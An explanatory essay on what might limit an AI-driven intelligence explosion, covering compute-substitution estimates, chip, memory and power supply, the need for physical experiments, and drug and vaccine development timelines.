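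Better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so a laboratory whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. This advantage may disappear if useful experiments must be close in size to the largest models, since those grow too. Davidson points out, however, that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade. The number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run therefore fell, yet algorithms kept improving. That is good evidence against a strict need for full-size experiments. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, since total computing for experiments grew quickly throughout those years.

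Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which would allow progress at least 30 times faster than today's. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so firms would have used far more computing per researcher if the two inputs replace each other easily. Using raw computing, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well above the level at which computing stops being essential. But when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead, the estimate was about zero, which would mean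 that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. The two economists had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much for research as for training. This nearly amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, but the second estimate depends on how that number changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. In response to a reader, the two economists redid the first calculation to account for better algorithms, which let researchers do more with each chip, and the elasticity fell to 0.89. That is within Davidson's range, but the margin of error includes one. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have since argued, in *The software intelligence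 explosion debate needs experiments*, that both sides rely on weak data. A laboratory could learn more by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of staff and computing, though that would be expensive.

### Models of self-improvement in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues look at how much each gain in AI capability speeds up research, so they don't have to choose an elasticity of substitution. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their calculation, AI progress would keep accelerating with no extra people or chips if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, compared with no clear gain from the tools of early 2025. Models had gained 16 points in roughly that time, so the reported gain works out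 to about 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself. They think staff probably overstate the gain, which would make the true figure even lower. But a recent rise can be missed in an average over more than a year, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

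*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models an intelligence explosion as requiring two kinds of fast progress. AI must take over more research tasks, or the remaining human tasks hold research back. It must also become more efficient, doing more work per unit of computing on the tasks it already has, or the fixed supply of chips is spread too thinly. Tadepalli drew the uncertain quantities at random many times, and an explosion followed in 49 percent of the draws. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of them. But the model covers only the computing that runs AI researchers and leaves out the computing for experiments and training, so the 49 percent figure doesn't bear on the dispute between Epoch AI and Davidson.

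Even with plenty of chips, developing a new model takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the cycle from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a speed limit from the same idea. If each cycle doubles the effect of an improvement and takes six months, the effect can double only once every six months, however much research a laboratory does in each cycle. A shortage of chips would also lengthen the cycle, because training runs can take longer with fewer chips.

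### Chips, memory and power in late 2026

In late 2026 chips are scarce even though their makers are expanding quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, had revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter, 41 percent more than a year earlier, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. The company plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment this year and expects to double its output of 2-nanometre chips, its most advanced, in 2027. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that because customers kept raising their orders, he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow.

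New chip plants take a long time to build and bring into production. In October TSMC announced another factory for 3-nanometre chips in Tainan. The target for volume production is the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%，全年增速上调至44%，考虑在美进一步扩产*. That is well over a year away, even for a company that has built many such plants. TSMC plans 13 factories in Taiwan over the next few years, including some for packaging chips, and five or six abroad.

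TSMC expects its revenue to grow 44 percent this year, far less than the 3.3-fold yearly growth of AI computing capacity. Part of the difference comes from better chips, and part from production shifting from phones and other products to AI. The second source is running out, because high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already brings in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue. Shifting all other production to this category would increase its revenue by less than half.

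Memory is also scarce. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory beside the processor. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that SK hynix, one of the main makers, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 and has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements. Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reports that Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028. Both companies have an interest in persuading customers to sign long contracts. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors who worry about a glut instead, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also warns of later overcapacity. A glut in 2028 would mean that chipmakers had ended the shortage in about two years.

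Data centres need sites and power connections as well as chips, and some communities refuse to host them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of projects over three years. That averages about $28 billion a year, less than half of what TSMC alone is investing in 2026, so cancellations have probably slowed the expansion only a little.

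Electricity could become a much tighter limit if AI computing keeps growing at its present pace. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and chips double their work per joule every two years, AI's electricity use would grow about 2.3-fold a year and reach 10 percent of that supply in four to six years. Long before then, the grid's spare capacity would not be enough, and data centres would need new power stations.

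### Chip plants in a robot economy

If machines replaced all human labour, every robot would need computing power as well as a body, and chip plants are among the most complicated factories in existence. In Binder's calculation, a fully automated economy doubles about once a year. A reader objected that leading-edge chip production would plausibly be the slowest part to double, and that even unlimited money might not speed up such a complex supply chain. The reader thought this might become a problem only after several doublings.

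Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the necessary capital, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by starting more plants. If chip capacity has to double every year and a plant takes 18 months to build, then plants with 1.8 times the existing capacity must be under construction at any moment. If a plant takes three years, that rises to seven times the existing capacity. This is possible if chips are a small part of the economy, but the makers of lithography machines and other specialised tools would have to expand just as fast.

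How small a part they are depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Using Carlsmith's central estimate, Binder calculates that one server can replace more than a hundred workers because, unlike them, it runs all day, and that it pays for itself in about a week. If robots and computing both cost ten times more than he assumes, the economy still doubles in a little over two years at current rates of factory use. He accepts that growth could be much slower if computing were a thousand times more expensive, though he expects costs to fall. He also concedes that a chip bottleneck inside a larger sector might not show up in his industry statistics. Some readers suggested that robots could use older kinds of chip, which are easier to make but use more electricity for the same work.

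## Experiments, and how far reasoning can replace them

AI researchers run their experiments on chips, so more chips let them run more experiments. But biologists, chemists and materials scientists have to grow, mix, heat or break something, and a faster computer does not make cells divide sooner. If a superintelligence needed as many of these physical experiments as people do, it would make discoveries in these fields at roughly today's pace. How much faster it could go depends on how many experiments it could replace with reasoning, and on how far laboratories could shorten the rest or run them in parallel.

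### Why thinking cannot supply a missing measurement

Suppose two theories fit every observation anyone has made so far, but predict different results for an experiment nobody has done. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under theory A / probability of the data under theory B).

If two theories make the existing data equally likely, the likelihood ratio is one and the odds between them don't change, however long anyone thinks. A reasoner may still prefer the simpler theory, but that preference was already part of the prior odds. Only an observation to which the theories assign different probabilities can change the odds.

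Reasoning can still replace many experiments. Engineers can use well-tested mechanics and old measurements of steel to predict when a new bridge would collapse, so they don't have to load each one until it does. Reasoning can also reveal that existing data distinguish between two theories. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and in 1915 Einstein showed, without any new observations, that general relativity accounted for the difference. General relativity also predicted how far the sun bends starlight, but nobody had measured this yet, so astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to check the prediction.

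Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a recent case from biology. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before publishing the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent. Two days later it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one was his. Having that idea at the start would have saved the team years. But Penadés could recognise which of the five was right only because his team had already done the experiments.

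### What sets the length of an experiment

Some experiments have to wait for living things to grow. A fast bacterium divides about every 20 minutes, and a typical human cell in culture about once a day. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 doublings, which is under seven hours for the bacterium and almost three weeks for the human cell. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives typical times for drug discovery: days to weeks to make a molecule, weeks to months to test whether it is toxic, then years of clinical trials and sometimes decades of watching for late effects.

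Wear and ageing are slow too, but engineers can often speed them up with heat. If a chemical reaction causes the damage, the speed-up from testing at a higher temperature is

speed-up = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)],

where E is the energy barrier of the reaction, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the normal and raised temperatures in kelvin. With a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a typical value for electronic parts, testing at 85°C instead of 25°C speeds up the damage about 96 times, so ten years of ageing takes a little over five weeks. The formula fails if the part breaks in a different way when hot, and the only way to find out is to compare it with parts that aged at the normal speed. It is no use at all for a mouse.

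Other experiments are short but have long queues. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that particle accelerators have only so many hours of beam time and telescopes only so many nights. A sample may need weeks of preparation, and the facility may need a safety review before anyone switches on the instrument. Building more instruments would shorten the queue, unlike the time a cell takes to divide, which doesn't depend on how many incubators there are.

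The number of experiments that must run in sequence matters at least as much as the length of each. Ten tests that each last a month take one month if a laboratory can run them at the same time, but ten months if each depends on the previous result. Amodei gave this dependence as a reason for doubting that biology could make a century of progress in one year.

### DeBardeleben's "scarcity inversion"

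Nathan DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, asks what would limit science if machines did nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people. He expects hypotheses, software and analysis to become abundant, and four things to become scarce by comparison: the selection of questions that deserve attention, access to the physical world to test them, the work of establishing which claims the evidence supports, and institutions that authorise the research and answer for its consequences.

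He illustrates this with an imaginary search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut them to 40. The people running the programme choose six to make, but there is instrument time for only two. Someone then has to connect the measurements to calibration records and the history of each sample before declaring a success.

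DeBardeleben himself raises the objection that selecting questions and evaluating evidence both involve reasoning, so very capable agents should make them easier too. He answers that a limit remains wherever a task needs something that computation cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or the authority of an institution. He concedes a good deal here, because physical access and authority are then the only two of his four limits that more intelligence could not ease directly. In his example, a better simulation would also make the cut from 10,000 to 40 much more reliable, while the cut from six to two came from a shortage of instruments.

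### Mathematics without a laboratory

In mathematics, a computer can both search for a proof and check it, and each failed attempt can immediately guide the next. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smooth flow to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Whether they do is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents, and *当数学堡垒被攻克，其他学科能否迎来AI突破时刻？* (季, 2026) reports that they took 88 hours. OpenAI had already disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October it published 722 manuscripts after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. According to DeBardeleben, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

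DeBardeleben also looks at a table of record-sized networks. Each entry gives the largest known network in which no point has more than a set number of links and every point can reach every other within a set number of steps. A computer can check a new entry exactly. By 7 October 2026, the table's maintainers had logged 192 new records that year, spread over 80 of its 126 entries. He cautions that the log for earlier years is incomplete and that the timing alone does not show that AI caused the surge.

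In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, the biomedical researcher Marinka Zitnik (2026) writes that checking a candidate in mathematics or in searches for better programs costs almost nothing, so a system can generate and score huge numbers of them. She contrasts this with biomedical tests, which are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Checking a proof shows whether it is valid, but a drug may fail to shrink a tumour in mice because the idea was wrong, the dose was too low or mice respond differently from people.

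Mathematicians have their own bottleneck in reviewing proofs. Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces proofs faster than people can review them. That would slow human understanding, but a computer-checked theorem is true whether or not anyone has read the proof, and other machines can build on it immediately.

### The backlog of untested ideas

Scientists in other fields already report having more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, included a survey of scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of that time on more research. According to Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 44 percent of the 637 respondents said their main bottleneck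 had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Some 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the time saved on verifying its output. Gamble (2026) observes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that in laboratory fields this verification is the same thing as the downstream bottleneck, because checking a prediction means doing the experiment.

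These are self-reports, and the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. They did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, although Codreanu told Gamble that many seem worth considering. Nearly a quarter of all respondents named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. So experiments are a common bottleneck today, but most of these scientists named something else.

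Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions with its AI model Claude, includes scenarios for how much faster research might become with AI. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a summary of the study on a Korean programmers' forum, reports that research output in statistics and computer science would about double with AI's present abilities, and rise by up to 15 or 16 times if AI took over every step that is not physical. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that laboratory work keeps the gains lower in biology and chemistry. The researchers say the scenarios depend on their assumptions and are not forecasts.

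### Two hundred tests for 318,000 designs

Protein design gives a more direct measure of how many experiments AI can save. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes asking an internal research model to design small proteins that attach tightly to five toxins in scorpion venom. The model generated 318,000 designs in 64 hours, according to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026). After the designs were filtered, two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, tested 211 of them. Seventeen met the criteria for binding, and together they covered four of the five toxins. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026) reports that none has yet been shown to neutralise venom.

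The model produced about 5,000 designs an hour, and about one in 1,500 was tested in a laboratory. Only 8 percent of those worked, so the tests were indispensable. The model could have generated millions more designs in a few weeks, but without a better way to choose among them, the laboratories would have had little reason to expect more successes.

On the other hand, 211 tests are not many, and laboratories can run tests like these at the same time. Claude did even better in an earlier run, described in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026). It succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and 22 to 35 percent of its designs bound. A specialist used to need weeks or months for each target. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, puts the computing for that run at 12,500 hours on Nvidia's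 H100 chips and guesses that the laboratory tests cost more than $100,000. So for a property as quick to measure as binding, experiments are more an expense than a barrier. They would slow the work much more if each design had to be tested in an animal for a year.

### Simulation

Even an imperfect simulation can save many experiments. Suppose ten out of 10,000 candidate materials would work. Someone testing them at random would need about 1,000 tests for each success. If a simulation passes 90 percent of the good candidates and 1 percent of the bad ones, it leaves nine good materials and about 100 bad ones to test. Roughly one in twelve of these works, so the simulation cuts the number of tests for each success by a factor of more than 80.

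But the calculation requires those two percentages, which scientists can learn only by comparing the simulation with real materials. DeBardeleben similarly says that a simulation's predictions depend on its equations, parameters and approximations, and on measurements that establish where to trust it. He expects both new measurements and well-kept old ones to become more valuable as simulation gets cheaper. If a superintelligence simulates materials of a kind nobody has measured, it doesn't know how often the simulation is wrong for them.

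Physicists have tested the laws of quantum mechanics extremely well, but exact calculations from those laws usually require too much computing to replace experiments. Describing the exact quantum state of *n* particles that can each be in two states generally takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, and quantum computers may eventually handle some of the hard cases. A superintelligence would probably find much better approximations, but it would need some measurements to learn which of them are accurate for an unfamiliar material.

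Real equipment also differs from any simulation of it. The AI Scientists' Last Exam is a benchmark in which AI models direct automated laboratories. Its first round involved 4,079 real experiments at two sites, averaging about 11 minutes each. 机器之心 reports that each laboratory has a "digital twin", a simulated copy where a model can test its plans, and that the designers use the real results to correct the copy. Among the models that completed every part of the exam, GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 41 out of 100.

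One of its tests simulated a pipetting machine that gradually drifted from the correct volume. The models adjusted their later steps to compensate, but mostly failed to recognise that the machine was faulty or to ask for a recalibration. Better models will presumably learn to do both, but they will still have to take some measurements to find the drift, because a simulation of a properly working machine would not reveal it.

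### Running tests in parallel

With enough laboratories, a superintelligence could run thousands of experiments at once. Luuk objects that this produces more results without shortening the wait for any of them, and that later experiments often depend on earlier ones. Both points are true, but a laboratory can partly overcome the second by preparing for every possible result.

Suppose a project has ten stages. Each has ten plausible options, and a month of testing reveals which is best. Going through the stages in order takes 100 tests and ten months. A laboratory could save time by running the first two stages together, testing all ten options for the first stage and, for each of those, all ten for the second. That takes 110 tests and one month. Pairing the remaining stages in the same way would finish the project in five months, with 550 tests. Running all ten stages at once would take only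 a month but about 11 billion tests.

Better judgement greatly reduces the number of tests this method needs. If a superintelligence could narrow each stage to two plausible options, running all ten stages at once would take 2,046 tests. Greater intelligence therefore makes laboratory capacity more useful, and vice versa, so estimates that consider only one of them will tend to understate the possible speed-up. The method does require that scientists can start a later stage without the physical product of an earlier one, so it could not be used to study a mouse's grandchildren before its children have been born.

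### Choosing better experiments

AI models have recently become good at choosing experiments, at least in AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. Claude designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, meaning it needed less than half as much computing for the same progress. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

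Another year of doubling at that pace would make AI about 37 times as efficient as the best experts. The trend must flatten eventually, since answering an open question takes at least one informative test. The trend also comes from a field where experiments give clear numerical results and the models were trained on a huge amount of earlier work. In a science where each test takes a year, cutting ten successive tests to four would save six years but still leave four years of testing.

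The evidence from biology is thinner. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a kind of scarring. He chose two candidates from his own reading and experience, and the AI agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of his drugs showed any benefit and two of the agent's blocked the scarring, but five drugs are far too few to measure skill.

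*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that AI models had derived from the scientists' own papers. When AI models did the rating instead, they agreed only weakly with the scientists. This is only limited evidence against letting AI choose experiments, because the study measured agreement with scientists, who also preferred ideas that resembled their own, and did not test which ideas were true. Peltz's experience shows that experts can be wrong too. TasteVal is better evidence of skill because it scored the choices by their results.

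### Getting more out of old data

The boldest claims for reasoning are about data that people already have. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of superintelligence, argued that people use only a tiny part of the information they receive. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

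The amount of information is rarely the problem, but the information has to be relevant to the question. Chemists estimate that there are about 10^33 molecules that might make useful drugs. Singling out one of them takes only about 110 bits, because 2^110 is roughly 10^33, while an uncompressed colour image with a million pixels contains 24 million bits. But a picture of an apple contains almost no information about which molecule would block a particular receptor in the brain.

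The webcam would not settle the question about gravity either. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's theories disagree about a falling apple by about one part in a billion, much less than a webcam can detect. The three frames are almost equally likely under both theories, so they barely favor one over the other. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he spoke of a hypothesis under consideration. His example is a good argument that a superintelligence would need few hints to think of the right theory, but the superintelligence would still need a more precise instrument, or an old record like Le Verrier's, to know that the theory was right.

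The same laws of physics operate everywhere, so evidence from almost any source can help reveal them. Biology has far more details that could have evolved differently, and these leave traces only in living things. Ying Kejun, a Stanford researcher whom 季 quotes, says that natural science depends heavily on what people can measure. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded because scientists had already collected the atomic positions for a very large number of proteins. They have no data that complete for most of biology. Ying compares one popular method, which counts which genes are active in a single cell at one moment, to describing a book by how often each letter occurs in it. A superintelligence would learn more from those counts than people do, but it couldn't identify the book from the counts alone, because many different books have the same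 ones.

### How much faster a better guesser could go

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, built a simple model of how much faster a more intelligent scientist could make discoveries. A scientist faces a pool of hypotheses, a fraction *r* of which are productive. Skill, β, is a number between zero and one. With probability β, the scientist picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that the next test succeeds is therefore

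π = β + (1 − β)·r.

Every test takes the same time whoever chose it. So the speed-up from greater skill is the ratio of the two chances:

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)·r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)·r].

Luuk gives a superintelligence a skill of 0.9 and a regular researcher 0.1. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligence succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and the researcher with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, a ratio of about 4.8. If each test takes 100 days, the superintelligence waits an average of 110 days for a success and the researcher waits 526.

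| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Researcher's chance per test | Superintelligence's chance per test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.7 times |
| 1 in 10 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 4.8 times |
| 1 in 100 | 0.109 | 0.901 | 8.3 times |
| almost none | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 times |

As productive hypotheses become rarer, the speed-up approaches 0.9/0.1, or nine, and Luuk concludes that it can never exceed nine, however hard the problem. He also finds a minimum time that skill cannot reduce. In one simulation, every test took 100 units of time, and even a perfect chooser needed about 900 units because it had to confirm about nine hypotheses one after another.

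The ceiling of nine follows from how Luuk defines skill. A researcher with a skill of 0.1 picks the best hypothesis in one test out of ten, no matter how rare good hypotheses are. Even if only one in a million were productive, this researcher would find it in about ten tests, which no chemist could do. If human skill instead made each choice ten times more likely to succeed than chance, the researcher would need about 100,000 tests. The superintelligence, still right nine times out of ten, would need just over one, making it about 90,000 times faster. In Luuk's own comparison with an almost random chooser, whose skill is 0.0009, the ceiling rises to 1,000.

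The result also depends on testing one hypothesis at a time. In the case where a tenth of hypotheses are productive, a researcher who could run 20 tests at once would have a 98.5 percent chance of at least one success in the first round. With that much laboratory capacity available to the researcher, the superintelligence would still save materials but almost no time.

A well-designed test can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a microbe, and that chemists can mix compounds without spoiling the result. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing a mixture of half of them, then half of whichever group contains the active one, and so on, takes ten. The saving grows with the size of the pool. With a million compounds, this method takes 20 tests instead of about 500,000. This contradicts Luuk's argument that more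 informative experiments would save only a constant factor, which his ceiling already covers.

Luuk calls the fixed length of each test his model's strongest assumption, but accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster once somebody had developed and validated them. If ten successive tests took a year each, a laboratory that spent two years developing a method that gave the same answer in a week would finish in a little over two years instead of ten. For a disease that takes decades to appear, the new method might be measuring a chemical in the blood that predicts it. Researchers would have to check the prediction in people whose later health they knew. This could take months if somebody had frozen blood samples 30 years ago and kept track of the donors, but otherwise it might take 30 years.

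## From a working design to wide use: vaccines, drugs and new materials

A working design can take years to reach wide use. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine went from design to public use in less than a year, but drugs designed with AI still go through clinical trials at close to the ordinary pace, and graphene is not yet widely used after more than twenty years.

### Moderna's vaccine

On 11 January 2020 Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. Two days later the American biotechnology company Moderna and government scientists settled on a vaccine, a strand of messenger RNA that makes a patient's cells produce the virus's spike protein so that the immune system learns to attack it. The dates below come from a March 2020 Moderna press release and from its president's testimony to Congress (Hoge 2021, in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*). A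 slide in Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020) divides the time before the first dose in the same way.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making and testing the first batch | 13 January to 24 February | 42 | 12% |
| Review of the trial plan, up to the first dose | 24 February to 16 March | 21 | 6% |
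| Clinical trials | 16 March to 30 November | 259 | 76% |
| Authorisation by the FDA, the American drug regulator | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | 5% |

A superintelligence that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, expresses this kind of reasoning with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI can speed up a fraction f of the work and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job can go at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. He guesses that AI could help with 30 percent of what holds back commercial aviation, which gives a limit of about 1.4. For the two days of vaccine design, the limit is 1.006.

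But the two days came at the end of a much longer project. Moderna had spent ten years and billions of dollars on messenger RNA, and had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015. It already knew that the spike protein was a good target and how to get RNA into cells inside tiny particles of fat. If we count from the company's founding in 2010, about 90 percent of the development time passed before anyone had seen the virus. A superintelligence might have shortened that decade a great deal, although much of it was spent on laboratory work and earlier clinical trials. Depending on the starting date, the same vaccine can therefore be used to argue that design hardly matters or that nearly all of the result depends on preparation.

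The trials were also much faster than usual. Drug developers normally test safety and dosage on a few people in Phase 1, look for signs of benefit in Phase 2, and compare the treatment with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large Phase 3 trial. A successful drug takes 10.5 years on average to get from Phase 1 to approval, according to ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024). Moderna took 277 days to get from its first dose to an emergency authorisation, about a fourteenth as long.

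It saved most of this time by overlapping steps that companies usually take one after another. Phase 2 began on 29 May, eleven days after Moderna announced early results from eight Phase 1 volunteers. Phase 3 began in July, while Phase 2 was still under way. The American government promised up to $955 million for trials and manufacturing, and in August it ordered millions of doses that might have proved useless. This let Moderna start production early, and it delivered 17.8 million doses within two weeks of authorisation.

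Money could not speed up the infections that the trial had to count. In phase 3, 30,000 participants received two doses four weeks apart, half of them of a placebo. Researchers counted cases only from two weeks after the second dose, so each participant contributed nothing to the main result for at least six weeks. Researchers then had to wait for participants to fall ill. In the final count, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had caught the disease, so the vaccine prevented 94 percent of cases (1 − 11/185).

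Nearly all the cases came from the placebo group, so a better vaccine would not have shortened the wait for them. If one unvaccinated person in 1,000 falls ill each month, 15,000 people on a placebo produce 15 cases a month, and collecting 150 takes ten months. For a disease that strikes one in 100,000 a month, the same trial would take more than 80 years. A larger trial would be faster, and deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers could give an answer in weeks. But the people who could most safely volunteer are young and healthy, so the trial would provide less evidence of how well the vaccine protects the old. Much of the wait therefore resulted from a choice about acceptable risk, which a society could make differently.

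Supply grew quickly after that. Moderna had delivered more than 45 million doses by 23 February 2021 and aimed for 300 million by the end of July, enough for 150 million people. When filling vials became a bottleneck, the company proposed putting up to 15 doses in each vial instead of ten. A superintelligence would probably find many such improvements, but Moderna still needed the regulator's consent to make this one.

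### Drugs designed with AI

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval in autumn 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug".

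This loose definition makes the drugs hard to count. The most careful count is probably *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, which Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues presented at a cancer conference in 2026. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), it found that 117 drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials, 60 had completed Phase 1, and eight had completed Phase 2. Other trackers list more than 173 programmes, but nobody has reconciled the lists.

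These drugs have done well in Phase 1. *Redefining drug discovery* cites an analysis in which 21 of 24 succeeded by the end of 2023, compared with 40 to 65 percent of drugs historically. With so few drugs, the true rate could plausibly be between 69 and 96 percent, a range that includes the FDA's rough figure of 70 percent for all drugs. In newer data from the health-data company IQVIA, AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a 75 percent success rate over three years, well above the rate for similar companies' other programmes (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*).

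The advantage disappears in Phase 2. About 40 percent of the AI drugs in the earlier analysis succeeded, which is close to the historical rate, and Roland also finds no difference from comparable programmes. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the contrast to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly shows whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing molecules that do. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on how well researchers understand the disease. Even the Phase 1 figure may overstate AI's advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes pursue familiar targets, where safety problems are less likely.

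Raising the success rate of drugs in Phase 2 trials would help much more than raising it in Phase 1. By the FDA's figures, about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent of those pass Phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent of those pass Phase 3, so roughly 6 percent pass all three. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 21 in 24, or about 88 percent, would increase this to about 8 percent, while doubling the Phase 2 rate would increase it to almost 13 percent. With the doubled Phase 2 rate, a company that tests one drug after another would need about half as many attempts on average to find a treatment, even if every trial took as long as before.

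Clinical trials take up most of the time. Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is the clearest example because AI proposed both its target and its molecule. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts its discovery stage at about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. The drug entered Phase 1 in 2021, and its developer, Insilico Medicine, gave the first Phase 3 patient a dose in September 2026. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. AI therefore saved about three years from a process that would otherwise have taken roughly thirteen. Making discovery instantaneous would save only another year and a half.

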